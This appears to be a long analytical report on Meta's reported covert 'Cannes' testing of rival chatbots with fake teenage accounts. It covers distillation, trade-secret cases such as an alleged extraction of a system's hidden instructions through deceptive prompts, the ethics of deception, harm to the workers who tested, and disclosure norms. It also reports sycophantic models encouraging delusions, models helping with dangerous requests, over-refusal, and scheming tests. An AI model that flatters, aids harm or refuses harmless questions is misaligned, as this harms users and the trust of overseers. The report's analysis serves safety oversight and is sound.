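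Leaving out the apology but keeping the explanation raised the share of harmless questions the model answered to 71 percent on one test and 60 percent on another. It still complied with no more than 6 percent of the harmful requests. Larger safety sets showed the same pattern.

Training on rivals' replies would affect teenagers who use Meta AI. Meta's model could learn excessive caution from a rival's standard refusals and turn away harmless questions about health or sex, or it might learn a better way to answer a child in crisis from detailed, sympathetic replies. The August round probably had more than enough replies to teach either style, even if each of the three chatbots supplied only a third of them.

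But a few hundred refusals don't make a model secure. In Kim and Kim's four sets of harder tests, designed to get around safeguards, the Llama model still complied about a fifth of the time, with or without the stock apology. More examples don't necessarily solve this. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) reports that safety training based on a set of 30,000 examples did not carry over well to new prompts, so the researchers switched to BeaverTails. Their training method was unusual, so the result doesn't set a general minimum number of examples, but it suggests that 45,000 replies on a narrow range of subjects might not prepare a model for other dangers.

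Meta would also have had to grade the replies before training on them. Many Cannes prompts aimed to make the chatbots fail, and a model trained on the failures would learn to give harmful answers. Training on the replies also could not reproduce safeguards outside the model. If a separate filter stopped ChatGPT's answer and displayed a warning, a model trained on the replies could learn the wording of the warning but would not gain the filter.

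The Cannes data was especially unsuitable for copying a rival's general ability. Anthropic says the Chinese campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and software tool use, and replies about eating disorders show little of these. It also says its safeguards don't carry over to models distilled from Claude. Training on the Cannes replies would do roughly the opposite, since a model could learn the rivals' caution but little of their skill.

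Small size therefore makes it implausible that Meta was copying ChatGPT as a whole, but it doesn't rule out that Meta trained on the replies to copy how its rivals speak to troubled teenagers.

OpenAI could not have used the pattern of messages to tell safety research from competitive intelligence either. Anthropic looks for huge volume in a few areas, repetitive prompts and subjects that are valuable for training. A safety benchmark also concentrates on a few subjects and may repeat its prompts with small changes. Even volume is unreliable, since DeepSeek's alleged campaign was only about three times the size of the August round.

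Countermeasures against distillation could endanger real children. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. If OpenAI did this to an account that seemed to belong to a Cannes worker but actually belonged to a suicidal 15-year-old, the child might get worse help.

### Trade secrets and false identities

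American trade-secret law generally lets a company study a competitor's product once it is on the market. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by examining it, but treats misrepresentation as an improper means of learning a secret. European Union law, which applies to Covalen in Dublin, similarly lets companies observe and test products available to the public.

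Either rule matters only if the rival has a secret, meaning information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. OpenAI's model parameters and training methods probably qualify, but an individual ChatGPT reply probably doesn't, because OpenAI gives them to anyone who asks. A weakness OpenAI hadn't discovered would also be hard to call its secret.

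Distillation is a harder case because a large collection of replies may reproduce abilities that cost the owner billions of dollars to develop. According to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler, it is unsettled whether distillation counts as stealing a secret or as a new form of reverse engineering, and whether breaking the terms of service turns lawful study into improper means.

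*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* could have answered part of this question. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued its Canadian competitor on 26 February 2025. It alleged that Pathway had posed as a medical provider in Florida to get past a restriction on non-medical use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). Pathway then allegedly used dozens of deceptive prompts to extract the system's hidden instructions. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway replied that questioning a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. Bloomberg Law noted another difficulty for OpenEvidence, which is that instructions that are easy to extract from a model may not have been secret.

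The court never resolved these arguments. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025 to pursue the allegations in its suit against Doximity. All three companies reported a settlement in principle on 15 October 2026 (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). Five days later, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the dispute was over.

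OpenEvidence's allegations against Pathway were stronger than any OpenAI could make about Cannes on the public facts. Pathway allegedly lied to get into a service meant for medical professionals, while the Cannes workers used false birth dates to get accounts that any teenager could open. Pathway also allegedly looked for hidden instructions, whereas the Cannes workers reportedly asked about subjects such as suicide and drugs.

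*Compulife v. Newman* shows that a competitor can be liable for taking even public information if it takes enough. Compulife's website gave life insurance quotes to anyone who asked, and its competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them in four days. In 2020 the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama held that collecting so much data by bot could be improper, although it considered manual access "unlikely ever" to be improper. The same court upheld a judgment against the competitors in August 2024, according to Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Review of Trade Secret Web-Scraping Case* (2025).

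Cannes was easily small enough for people to do by hand. If 300 workers had split 45,000 prompts evenly and spent two minutes on each prompt, each worker would have needed about five hours. *Compulife* therefore helps Meta more than it hurts, and California judges would not have to follow it anyway. The ruling is a much greater threat to a company that uses software to collect millions of replies. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the ruling to unauthorized distillation.

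### When competition law might matter

Rumman Chowdhury's remark about "anticompetitive practices", quoted by The Next Web, expressed a suspicion about motive but did not identify a breach of competition law. American antitrust law mainly targets agreements that restrict competition and companies that use improper methods to gain or keep a monopoly. Meta acted alone in studying its rivals, so the law on agreements is unlikely to apply.

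The results could raise an antitrust problem if a powerful company used them to shut out rivals. For example, if Meta, which owns WhatsApp, cited failures in a secret test to justify keeping ChatGPT off the app but exempted Meta AI from the same test, regulators would have good reason to ask whether safety was a pretext.

Cooperating with a competitor can carry more antitrust risk than secretly testing its chatbot. Two AI companies that exchange safety results might also discuss prices or launch dates, or agree that neither will offer stricter protections than the other. They can reduce this risk by exchanging only what the test requires and publishing the results. Antitrust risk is a poor reason not to tell a rival that its chatbot endangers children.

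### Criteria that outsiders could check

The way a company organizes its testing can distinguish safety research from commercial intelligence-gathering, which neither the prompts nor the law does reliably. Before a safety test starts, the company should write down its purpose, the subjects, the scoring rules and the decisions that the results will inform. Registering the research, as Longpre and colleagues proposed, would provide a dated record of this plan. Without such a record, a company can collect replies for any reason and call the work safety research after a journalist finds out.

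The plan should also limit how the company uses the replies and say when it will delete them. The limits should cover indirect uses, such as grading training data or guiding the people who write examples.

Keeping the replies away from product teams would make such limits easier to enforce, but engineers still have to know what needs fixing. The safety staff could give them failure rates and descriptions of the problems but withhold the rival's actual wording. Meta could then learn that ChatGPT handled eating disorders far better than Meta AI without giving its engineers thousands of ChatGPT's answers. Some of the withheld answers might have helped Meta protect children, but it could ask OpenAI for permission to use any that were especially good.

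Publishing the results and telling the rival about serious flaws are the easiest criteria for outsiders to check. These steps also benefit the public most, whatever the tester's motives.

The watchdog report in the comparison below is Common Sense Media's test of Meta AI. The group also publishes ratings for parents and teachers, as Torney told the senators.

| Case | Safety purpose fixed in advance | Limits on data use | Replies kept from product teams | Results published | Rival told of serious flaws |
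|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannes | Unknown | Meta denies training on the results, other limits unknown | Unknown | No | No |
| OpenAI's tests of Claude before the August 2025 access dispute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but OpenAI used the results to adjust its models | No | Unknown |
| Agreed tests between Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes, before publication |
| Common Sense Media's test of Meta AI | Unknown | Unknown | Not applicable | Yes | Yes, two business days before publication |
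| The three campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 | No, the alleged purpose was training | None known | No, according to Anthropic | No | None reported |

Cannes fails both of the criteria that outsiders can check, and the rest depend on records that Meta has not released. Outsiders therefore have little reason to accept Meta's description of the work, though this doesn't prove that Meta was gathering commercial intelligence. Two answers are unknown even for the tests that the companies agreed to, and the companies could easily have supplied them by publishing their rules for handling each other's replies.

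### What would settle Meta's denial

Nobody outside Meta can check whether it trained on the Cannes replies. Tishler describes the same problem in trade-secret cases, where a company accused of distillation can say it used a rival's model only to check its own. When Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he admitted that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models and called it standard practice "to use other AIs to validate your AI".

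Comparing Meta AI's answers with ChatGPT's would not show whether Meta used ChatGPT's replies. The two might use similar phrases because they were trained on the same public websites, many of which contain text generated by ChatGPT. Different phrases wouldn't rule this out either, since Meta's annotators could have reworded the replies.

The best evidence would be Meta's records of which files it used to train each model since the first round of Cannes. An independent auditor could search those files for exact and near copies of the replies in the spreadsheets. To detect rewritten answers, the auditor would also need the logs showing who opened or copied the spreadsheets, and the instructions that Meta and Covalen gave annotators. If the auditor found no copies, and nobody who produced training data had seen the replies, Meta's denial would be very credible. The auditor could report that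 finding without publishing the training data or any child persona's conversation.

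## Deception and the people it affects

An auditor could establish what Meta did with the replies, but not whether collecting them under false names was wrong. That depends partly on who was deceived. A lie usually wrongs people by leading them to do something they would have refused if they had known the truth. A chatbot is an unlikely victim because it seems to lose nothing by answering an adult who claims to be 13.

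The operator has a better complaint, because OpenAI might have refused to answer a competitor's test questions and the dummy accounts took that choice away. But the company's loss seems small. ChatGPT gives the same kind of answers to any teenager who opens an account, and OpenAI has no good reason to hide from the public how its product treats children. The more serious objections concern the workers who had to play the children, any staff who read the conversations and believed them, and real teenagers who might have had to wait for help.

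### Where deception is accepted

Several professions allow deception but have rules that limit how much is used and on whom. American fair-housing groups send pairs of testers, often one Black and one white, to ask about the same apartment while posing as renters with similar incomes and needs. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, alleged that a Virginia company had repeatedly told her it had no vacancies while telling a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court held that Coleman could sue even though she had never intended to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, including people who suspect they will be lied to.

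Housing testers try to deceive no more than the comparison requires. They ask what an ordinary applicant would ask and invent only the details that make the two testers alike. A false birth date meets this standard if the aim is to learn what a minor's account receives. Some other choices in Cannes are harder to defend. Mint reports that the French prompt about a real teenager's suicide named the boy, who was bisexual, and invited the chatbot to agree that he might have lived if he had been straight. A tester could reasonably want to know whether a chatbot blames a victim's sexuality for his death, but an invented boy would have served almost as well, and there is no sign that anyone asked the real boy's family.

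The federal regulation on housing tests paid for with government grants has also barred testing by anyone with an economic interest in the outcome and by licensed competitors of the business being tested. Under an equivalent rule for chatbots, Meta could not have hired Covalen to test ChatGPT.

Mystery shopping is a more favorable precedent for Meta, because companies send pretend customers to their rivals' shops. Under guidelines from ESOMAR, an international association of market researchers, companies should tell their own staff that mystery shoppers may visit. A rival's staff can't be warned, so shoppers should take up little of their time and avoid identifying them. A salesperson on commission may lose a real customer while serving a pretend one. ChatGPT can answer thousands of people at once, so most Cannes prompts probably took up nobody's time, and the burden would become serious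 only if a message reached a person.

Journalists have to show that deception is necessary. America's Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to avoid undercover methods "unless traditional, open methods will not yield information vital to the public". Meta can argue that it needed teenagers' accounts, but it cannot argue that open methods had failed, because it is not known to have asked its rivals for such accounts. It also gave the public no information, unlike the Wall Street Journal's reporters, who published what they found when they posed as minors.

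Universities review research involving deception before it begins. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if a study has significant value and no honest method would work. Researchers may not deceive people about a study likely to cause severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception as soon as feasible and let participants withdraw their data.

An ethics board might still have allowed Cannes, because American research rules protect living people and a chatbot isn't one. This gap caused trouble in 2021, when researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities emailed websites under invented names to ask how they handled requests under privacy laws. Princeton's board had decided that the study did not involve human subjects, but people had to answer the emails, and some feared a lawsuit or consulted lawyers. The lead researcher apologized, and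 the team stopped the study. A board reviewing a project like Cannes would need to ask who might read the messages, as well as what kind of system receives them.

Meta also did not give the explanation that the psychologists' code requires after a deception. If it had given the three companies a list of the dummy accounts after each round, they could at least have removed the invented children from their records.

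### The people who played the children

The people who carry out a deceptive test can also need protection. The University of Bristol's *Do no harm*, about mental health researchers, found that some had thoughts of self-harm or suicide linked to their work, and that few had access to a well-being plan. *Do no harm* urges ethics committees to assess the psychological risk to researchers as well as to participants.

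According to Mint, one former Cannes worker told WIRED that everyone they knew on the project was "completely gobsmacked" by some of the prompts, and wondered whether the workers would get into trouble. This person chose to speak to a reporter, and their account doesn't show how many of the hundreds of workers felt the same way.

Covalen's staff had described similar work before the August round of Cannes ended. In July 2025 The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that some of them had spent entire shifts writing prompts for Meta's own AI while posing as pedophiles seeking abuse material, or as suicidal people seeking ways to harm themselves. One worker had dreams of being the victim and, far worse, of being the perpetrator. Staff also complained that their wellness breaks were inconsistent in length. They earned an average of €29,700 a year, and more than 100 had joined the Communications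 Workers Union.

Nicholas Bennett, the former translator who joined Covalen in 2024, gave a similar account in WIRED's April 2026 story *‘It’s Undignified’*. Bennett called the work grueling and said at one stage the annotators "had to spend days on end pretending to be suicidal or a pedophile". The woman who spoke to the Irish Examiner said trainers had to "think like a predator".

In all these cases Meta was testing or training its own models, so no rival was deceived. The harm to workers therefore doesn't come mainly from the lack of a rival's permission, and a test of ChatGPT that OpenAI had agreed to could have been just as distressing. Secrecy can make the harm worse, because workers who aren't allowed to discuss their work have fewer ways to get support.

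*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (December 2024) found little research on how red teaming affects the people who do it. Most of the evidence came from content moderators, who review harmful posts. At one consultancy, 140 former moderators were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Meta had settled a lawsuit with traumatized Facebook moderators years before Cannes, IBTimes UK notes, so it knew such work could be dangerous.

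Red teamers have to imagine harmful material and draw it out of the model, as well as look at it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this active role creates risks of its own. They cite a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when the learner communicated only by text.

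A second comparison, with actors, fits Cannes better because most of its personas were troubled children rather than attackers. Some actors who played patients with depression for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms in daily life. Pendse and colleagues reason mainly from other occupations and did not measure harm to red teamers. They acknowledge that testers in an earlier Anthropic study felt positive about the work.

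Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured participants' distress in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They asked 20 South Koreans who had attended less prestigious universities to spend 45 minutes getting chatbots to produce insulting stereotypes about people like them. The average increase in distress was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers count as a large effect. Five people reacted badly enough that the team recommended follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that the future might not turn out well.

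The study also found that self-esteem did not fall significantly, that many participants felt they were protecting others, and that 14 of the 20 wanted more time. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers measured distress right after the session, so the results don't show how long it lasted. The participants were also attacking their own identity, which most Cannes workers presumably were not.

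The amount of exposure matters too. Kim's participants sent an average of about 27 messages each. With 300 workers, the August round of Cannes would have meant 150 messages each, more than five times as many but still only a few hours' work. The days annotators spent playing abusers for Meta's own models may have done more damage. For workers who did both, Cannes would have added to an existing strain.

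Kim and colleagues' precautions show what a careful employer could do:

- They warned applicants about the content and turned away seven who showed signs of trauma.
- Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay.
- Researchers with training in counseling psychology watched for distress.
- After the task came a breathing exercise, a conversation about the experience and a week's access to free counseling.

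Pendse and colleagues recommend further measures for people who do this work regularly. Workers can use a separate computer profile for the role and take time afterwards to step out of it, as actors do. Managers can vary the assignments so that nobody plays a suicidal child all week. Red teamers could discuss their feelings with colleagues elsewhere without revealing confidential flaws. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) looks at how to warn online pieceworkers about psychological risks before they accept a task. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) recommends extending content moderators' protections to red teamers, though it does not claim that content moderation causes mental illness.

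It isn't publicly known which of these protections the Cannes workers had. The Journal mentions wellness breaks, which suggests that Covalen provided some support, and it may also have offered counseling. The important questions are whether workers could refuse the worst prompts without penalty and whether help continued after they left.

Many Covalen workers soon left. The company announced 420 redundancies in November 2025 and later moved 108 of those people to other work, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026). Many of those affected were annotators. Workers involved in the talks said the company offered only the legal minimum redundancy pay, so anyone with less than two years' service would get nothing. Union members went on strike on 6 January.

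In April, Covalen proposed to cut 700 more jobs, about 500 of them held by annotators, according to Infobae's *Meta elimina más de 700 empleos asociados al entrenamiento de modelos* (2026). Bennett's was among them, the Los Angeles Times reports. Meta made people who lost a job at one of its contractors wait six months before working for another, according to The Irish Times' *Government intervention sought as 700 jobs threatened at Meta contractor Covalen* (2026). The Irish Examiner reports that migrants on a general employment permit have six months to find a new job. For them, Meta's rule could close off the most obvious employers for that whole period.

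Nobody has reported how many Cannes workers lost their jobs. But the psychological effects of moderation can last long after the work ends, so support that ends with the job may end too early. Workers who fear redundancy, or whose right to stay in the country depends on having an employer, are also less likely to object to a prompt.

### False crises and real ones

A message to a chatbot can now lead people to intervene. In August 2025 OpenAI said human reviewers examined conversations in which users planned to harm others, and could refer imminent threats to the police. On 29 September it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link an account to a teenager's. If its systems detect signs that the teenager may be considering self-harm, a small, specially trained team reviews the case. If the team sees acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message or phone notification.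 OpenAI also said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a life was in danger and it could not reach a parent.

Many services respond to a crisis only by automatically showing the user a crisis line. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that the companion chatbots Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users who mentioned self-harm to help. Chub AI and Nomi also had no dedicated safety or moderation staff, so a false crisis could not have distracted them. Outside tests could be especially useful for services like these.

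There is no public evidence that Cannes triggered a human review, an alert to a parent or a call to emergency services. None of the three companies has alleged any of these, and the published accounts of WIRED's report don't mention them.

The dates and the design of OpenAI's system also make some of these effects unlikely. The August round ended before OpenAI introduced parental alerts. Later rounds could have set off an alert only if someone had linked a parent's account to the dummy account, and nothing suggests that Covalen did. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors late that year. The more plausible risk is that reviewers at OpenAI or Google read some of the conversations about violence or suicide and took them seriously.

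Meta had reason to foresee this. It told the Irish Examiner that people will always be involved in reviewing its most severe cases, including child safety and suicide, where these lead to reports to law enforcement. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Meta's contractors could also see personal information in AI projects. Meta could therefore expect a rival to have people in these roles too.

The size of the effect would depend on how many messages reached the reviewers. "Hundreds" of the 3,748 prompts in WIRED's spreadsheet dealt with suicide and self-harm. If these made up 10 percent of the spreadsheet, and the August round had the same mix, that round contained about 4,500 such prompts. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even if all 4,500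 prompts had gone to ChatGPT in one week from separate accounts, they would have added less than 0.4 percent to that number.

A small team of reviewers is easier to overload. Suppose a team can handle 100 alerts an hour and receives 90, arriving at random. In the simplest model of a queue, which treats the team as a single reviewer, the average time from an alert to a decision is

1 / (100 − 90) = 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes.

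Five false alerts an hour would raise the wait to 1 / (100 − 95) = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. The workload would grow by less than 6 percent, but a real teenager in danger would wait twice as long. At that rate, 4,500 false alerts would last a little over five weeks. The same five alerts would barely lengthen the wait if the team had plenty of spare capacity. OpenAI has not published enough about its team to show which case is closer to the truth.

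False alerts could also do harm after the queue has cleared. A company that discovers many invented crises may raise its threshold for alerting parents, and then miss a real child in crisis. From July 2027, a California law requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Covert tests would also inflate those numbers unless the operator could identify them.

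Testers can avoid most of this without identifying themselves to the operator. They could spread the prompts over several weeks and leave out threats that would require an immediate response. A university could also keep a sealed list of the test accounts and answer an operator's emergency inquiry at any hour, telling the operator's reviewer only whether the account in question belonged to a tester.

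### Whether children gain from the deception

Meta's defenders can reply that real children face these dangers every day. Torney, of Common Sense Media, told the Senate that children were using chatbots "right now, at massive scale". A false birth date is trivial compared with a chatbot that helps a 13-year-old plan a suicide. Even a distressing shift may be worthwhile if the worker agreed to it, had proper support and found a flaw that could lead to a death.

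This is a strong reply, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it or warns the people at risk. Because Meta kept the results to itself, only children using Meta AI could have benefited.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate also deceived OpenAI for *Fake Friend*, but the August round of Cannes used at least 750 times as many prompts as the center sent through its dummy accounts. The public also benefited far more from the center's work, because the center published its findings and both OpenAI and parents could respond.

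Publication doesn't guarantee a fix either. According to Better Internet for Kids, the center's retest after the launch of GPT-5 still found many harmful answers, and 99 percent of the replies encouraged the user to continue the conversation. Companies therefore have to show the benefit to children through what changed after a test. Meta could do this by naming the changes it made to Meta AI because of Cannes. It could also tell the former workers about those changes. Pendse and colleagues note that moderators rarely see the effects of their work, and that a sense of purpose can help protect people who do it.

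## Disclosure and the rules proposed for testing deployed chatbots

Suppose a Cannes worker posing as a 13-year-old asked ChatGPT about losing weight and got advice that could put a real child in the hospital. Meta could tell OpenAI, warn the public, inform a regulator, or record the reply and tell no one. American law does not clearly require it to tell anyone. Companies must report dangerous defects in consumer products they make, import or sell, but this duty doesn't cover a competitor's products. Courts also rarely hold a company liable for failing to warn strangers about a danger that someone else created.

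### Should a company warn its rival?

The moral case for a warning is much stronger than the legal one. Sending OpenAI the conversation might take Meta an hour, and it could prevent a death. OpenAI might never find the failure itself, because the exchange would look like millions of others. Meta's best defense for breaking a contract by using dummy accounts is that they served child safety, so it can't reasonably withhold a warning once it has its data.

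Meta's lawyers would probably point out that by giving the warning, the company admits it used false accounts. A strict duty to report could therefore lead companies to test less, or to avoid reading the replies closely. Anonymous reporting would reduce this problem, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three allowed it. Anthropic's was one of the three, but OpenAI's and Google's were not.

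The rival may not want the warning either. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an analysis for investors, points out that a documented warning creates a record of a known risk. Elon Musk, who has proposed that AI companies test one another, said the liability would be "enormous" if a company released a model after a rival had warned about it. But the record also gives the company a strong reason to fix the problem, as a parent would want.

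A competitor could abuse the process by sending hundreds of trivial complaints or by timing a public accusation to spoil a product launch. That risk is a good reason to limit the duty to serious failures and to require evidence, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about a chatbot that endangers a suicidal child.

A tester who finds a problem in ChatGPT should normally tell OpenAI first, because only OpenAI can fix it. The case for telling the public depends on what parents could do with the information. For example, parents who know that a chatbot often gives dangerous advice in reply to ordinary questions can keep a vulnerable child away from it. A regulator can demand answers from a company that ignores a private warning and, unlike a rival company, it has no competing product to promote.

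### How disclosure works for software

People who find security flaws in software usually follow a routine called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, with enough detail for the company to reproduce it. The company confirms the flaw and releases a patch, and then one or both sides publish an account of the flaw. If the company does nothing, the finder may publish anyway after a deadline, commonly 90 days. A neutral coordinator can handle contact between the two sides. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which normally publishes after 45 days.

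When researchers report a software security flaw privately and set a deadline for publishing it, the secrecy stops attackers from using the flaw before a patch is ready, and the deadline stops the company from ignoring it. Both reasons apply less well to a chatbot that gives a child bad advice.

Software flaws can usually be reproduced on demand, but a chatbot may fail only some of the time. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 5 percent of the time, and an engineer sends the question ten times to check a report. The chance of seeing no dangerous answer is

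0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, or 60 percent.

The engineer would need 59 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. Yet if 100,000 teenagers asked the same question, about 5,000 would get the dangerous answer.

OpenAI's safety bounty requires that reported hijackings of AI agents succeed at least half the time. That threshold is a sensible way to screen out weak reports, but it would be far too high for advice about suicide. Some failures would easily meet it, such as those in the API test for *Fake Friend*, where the 36 prompts that produced harmful replies did so about 89 percent of the time. A report about a chatbot should therefore give the failure rate and the number of attempts, not just one alarming conversation.

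There may also be no single fix of the kind that OpenAI's bounty looks for. A programmer can often correct a few faulty lines of code, but a chatbot's answer depends on its training, its hidden instructions, its filters and the age on the account. Changing any of these may lower the failure rate without bringing it to zero, or make the chatbot refuse harmless questions. A tester would also need about 580 unrelated prompts before the change and as many after it to have an 80 percent chance of confirming that a failure rate had dropped from 5 to 2 percent. A tester who had to stay silent until the problem was completely fixed might never be able to disclose it.

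The biggest difference is that a chatbot's flaw can harm users even while it is secret. An attacker has to learn about a software flaw to exploit it, so keeping it secret protects users. But a 13-year-old with an eating disorder can get dangerous advice from a chatbot just by asking for help, whether or not anyone has published the problem. The chatbot in the earlier example, which gave 500 dangerous answers about suicide a week, would give about 6,400 during a 90-day silence.

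If a chatbot gives a harmful answer only when a question is worded unusually, publishing that wording could help people misuse the chatbot, so testers should give the company time to respond first. If an ordinary question is enough, a long delay in publishing mainly protects the company's reputation. Testers can warn parents about the subject and the failure rate without publishing the prompt.

### Who should receive the report

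A flaw may affect several companies. Apps built on another company's model inherit its basic level of safety, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy notes, and the same prompt may work on competing models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that organizations receiving reports don't share them with others by default, so the finder has to contact every affected company. The forms vary widely in length; OpenAI's bounty form had seven fields and one from MITRE, an American research organization, had 53. Only one of the 12 reporting systems gave guidance on reporting child sexual abuse material, even though a tester who attached an illegal image could be committing a crime.

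FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that these researchers built, lets a finder write one report and send it to several developers and coordinators. Early questions sort the report, and the form shows only the fields that apply. The developers who advised on the tool wanted to know which model and version had failed, whether the user reached it through an app or an API, and where the user was. The team consulted 49 experts between June and August 2025, including two people from OpenAI and one each from Google and Meta. The August round of Cannes took place that same summer, but nothing suggests that the person from Meta knew about it.

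OpenAI already has an outbound disclosure policy for flaws it finds in someone else's software. OpenAI validates each finding, has a security engineer review it and reports it privately. It usually publishes only with the other company's consent. But it may go public or inform an authority without consent if the company is unlikely to act, attackers are already using the flaw, or disclosure is essential to protect people's safety.

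OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for disclosure, because OpenAI expects AI to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. That may be reasonable for a complicated program, but without a deadline, a failure that affects children could stay private for months. The policy covers security flaws, not harmful answers, but its exceptions would suit Cannes well, since safety should clearly outweigh the operator's wish for privacy when a chatbot endangers a child.

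OpenAI is less flexible when it receives information. According to its security page, people who use its encrypted form to report a security incident must share the information "unconditionally". This appears to mean that Meta couldn't use the form to set a publication date or limit what OpenAI did with the report.

### The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

Competitors can agree to share unfavorable findings with each other, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in a joint exercise in June and early July 2025. Using APIs with some filters relaxed, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

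For its broadest test, Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user and invent difficult situations from 250 starting instructions. This model held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with the tested models and another 250 of 80 turns. A second Claude model scored the results, usually without being told which model it was scoring.

When GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with something dangerous, it had usually taken only a simple, direct request, though their instructions encouraged cooperation. OpenAI's o3 did better but refused unnecessarily in about 4 percent of conversations, compared with less than 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, agreeing too readily with the user. In the worst cases, a model first urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began encouraging the delusions a few turns later. Bowman and colleagues found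 this especially often in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. A company's criticism of a rival is easier to believe when the company also publishes results like this about its own product.

OpenAI in turn found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. On tests for scheming, or deceptive behavior in pursuit of a goal, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best.

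Neither company offered these results as an exact ranking. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude appeared to do worse than o3 until the researchers accounted for errors by the automatic grader. Another test reused prompts developed to defeat OpenAI's own models, which gave Claude an advantage. Meta would need to explain its scores for rivals in the same way.

The exercise also provides little evidence about children, since none of the tests used an account with a child's birth date. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. The exchange therefore mostly confirmed what OpenAI knew, but outside confirmation is still useful to a public that can't see a company's internal tests.

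The reports came out on 27 August, about seven weeks after testing ended. That was shorter than the usual 90 days for software vulnerabilities, but it would be too long to wait before telling a company that its chatbot was giving dangerous advice to 13-year-olds. The two companies could share results privately at any point, so a similar agreement for child safety could require testers to report urgent failures to the operator immediately, with the full report to follow.

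### The second exchange that apparently fell through

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that OpenAI and Anthropic had completed another exchange, though they came close to a deal, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* reported that the proposed agreement would have been legally binding and given each company API access to the other's commercial models. The agreement would have barred each company from keeping the other's data.

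Mint described the talks in September as ongoing. Ehsan, relying on another outlet's summary, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal. The Information's headline fits Ehsan's version better, but neither company's reasons are public.

Ehsan suggests that exposing weaknesses harms a company immediately, while the safety benefit is spread across the public. A tester could also use the replies to train its own model, a practice called distillation. These are plausible reasons for a company to withdraw, though they are Ehsan's inferences. They would matter less for a test of how a chatbot answers teenagers, because anyone with a teenager's account can already see the answers.

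The ban on keeping data would have reduced the risk of distillation but could also have made the findings impossible to check. An independent body could solve this by storing the replies and barring both companies from using them for development. It could also include smaller developers, which would address Ehsan's worry that two dominant companies might certify each other and make it harder for others to compete.

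### HackerOne's safe harbor

A company that won't sign an agreement with each tester can instead make one promise to all of them, using the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that HackerOne launched on 20 January 2026. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorized, promises not to take legal action and grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. The company also promises to support researchers if a third party pursues claims over authorized work. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

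The safe harbor's promise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If Meta adopted it, people who tested Meta AI would gain protection, but only OpenAI could protect Covalen's workers when they tested ChatGPT. Adoption also doesn't add to the products a company has opened to testing, so a company could display the safe harbor's badge and still leave out its teenage accounts.

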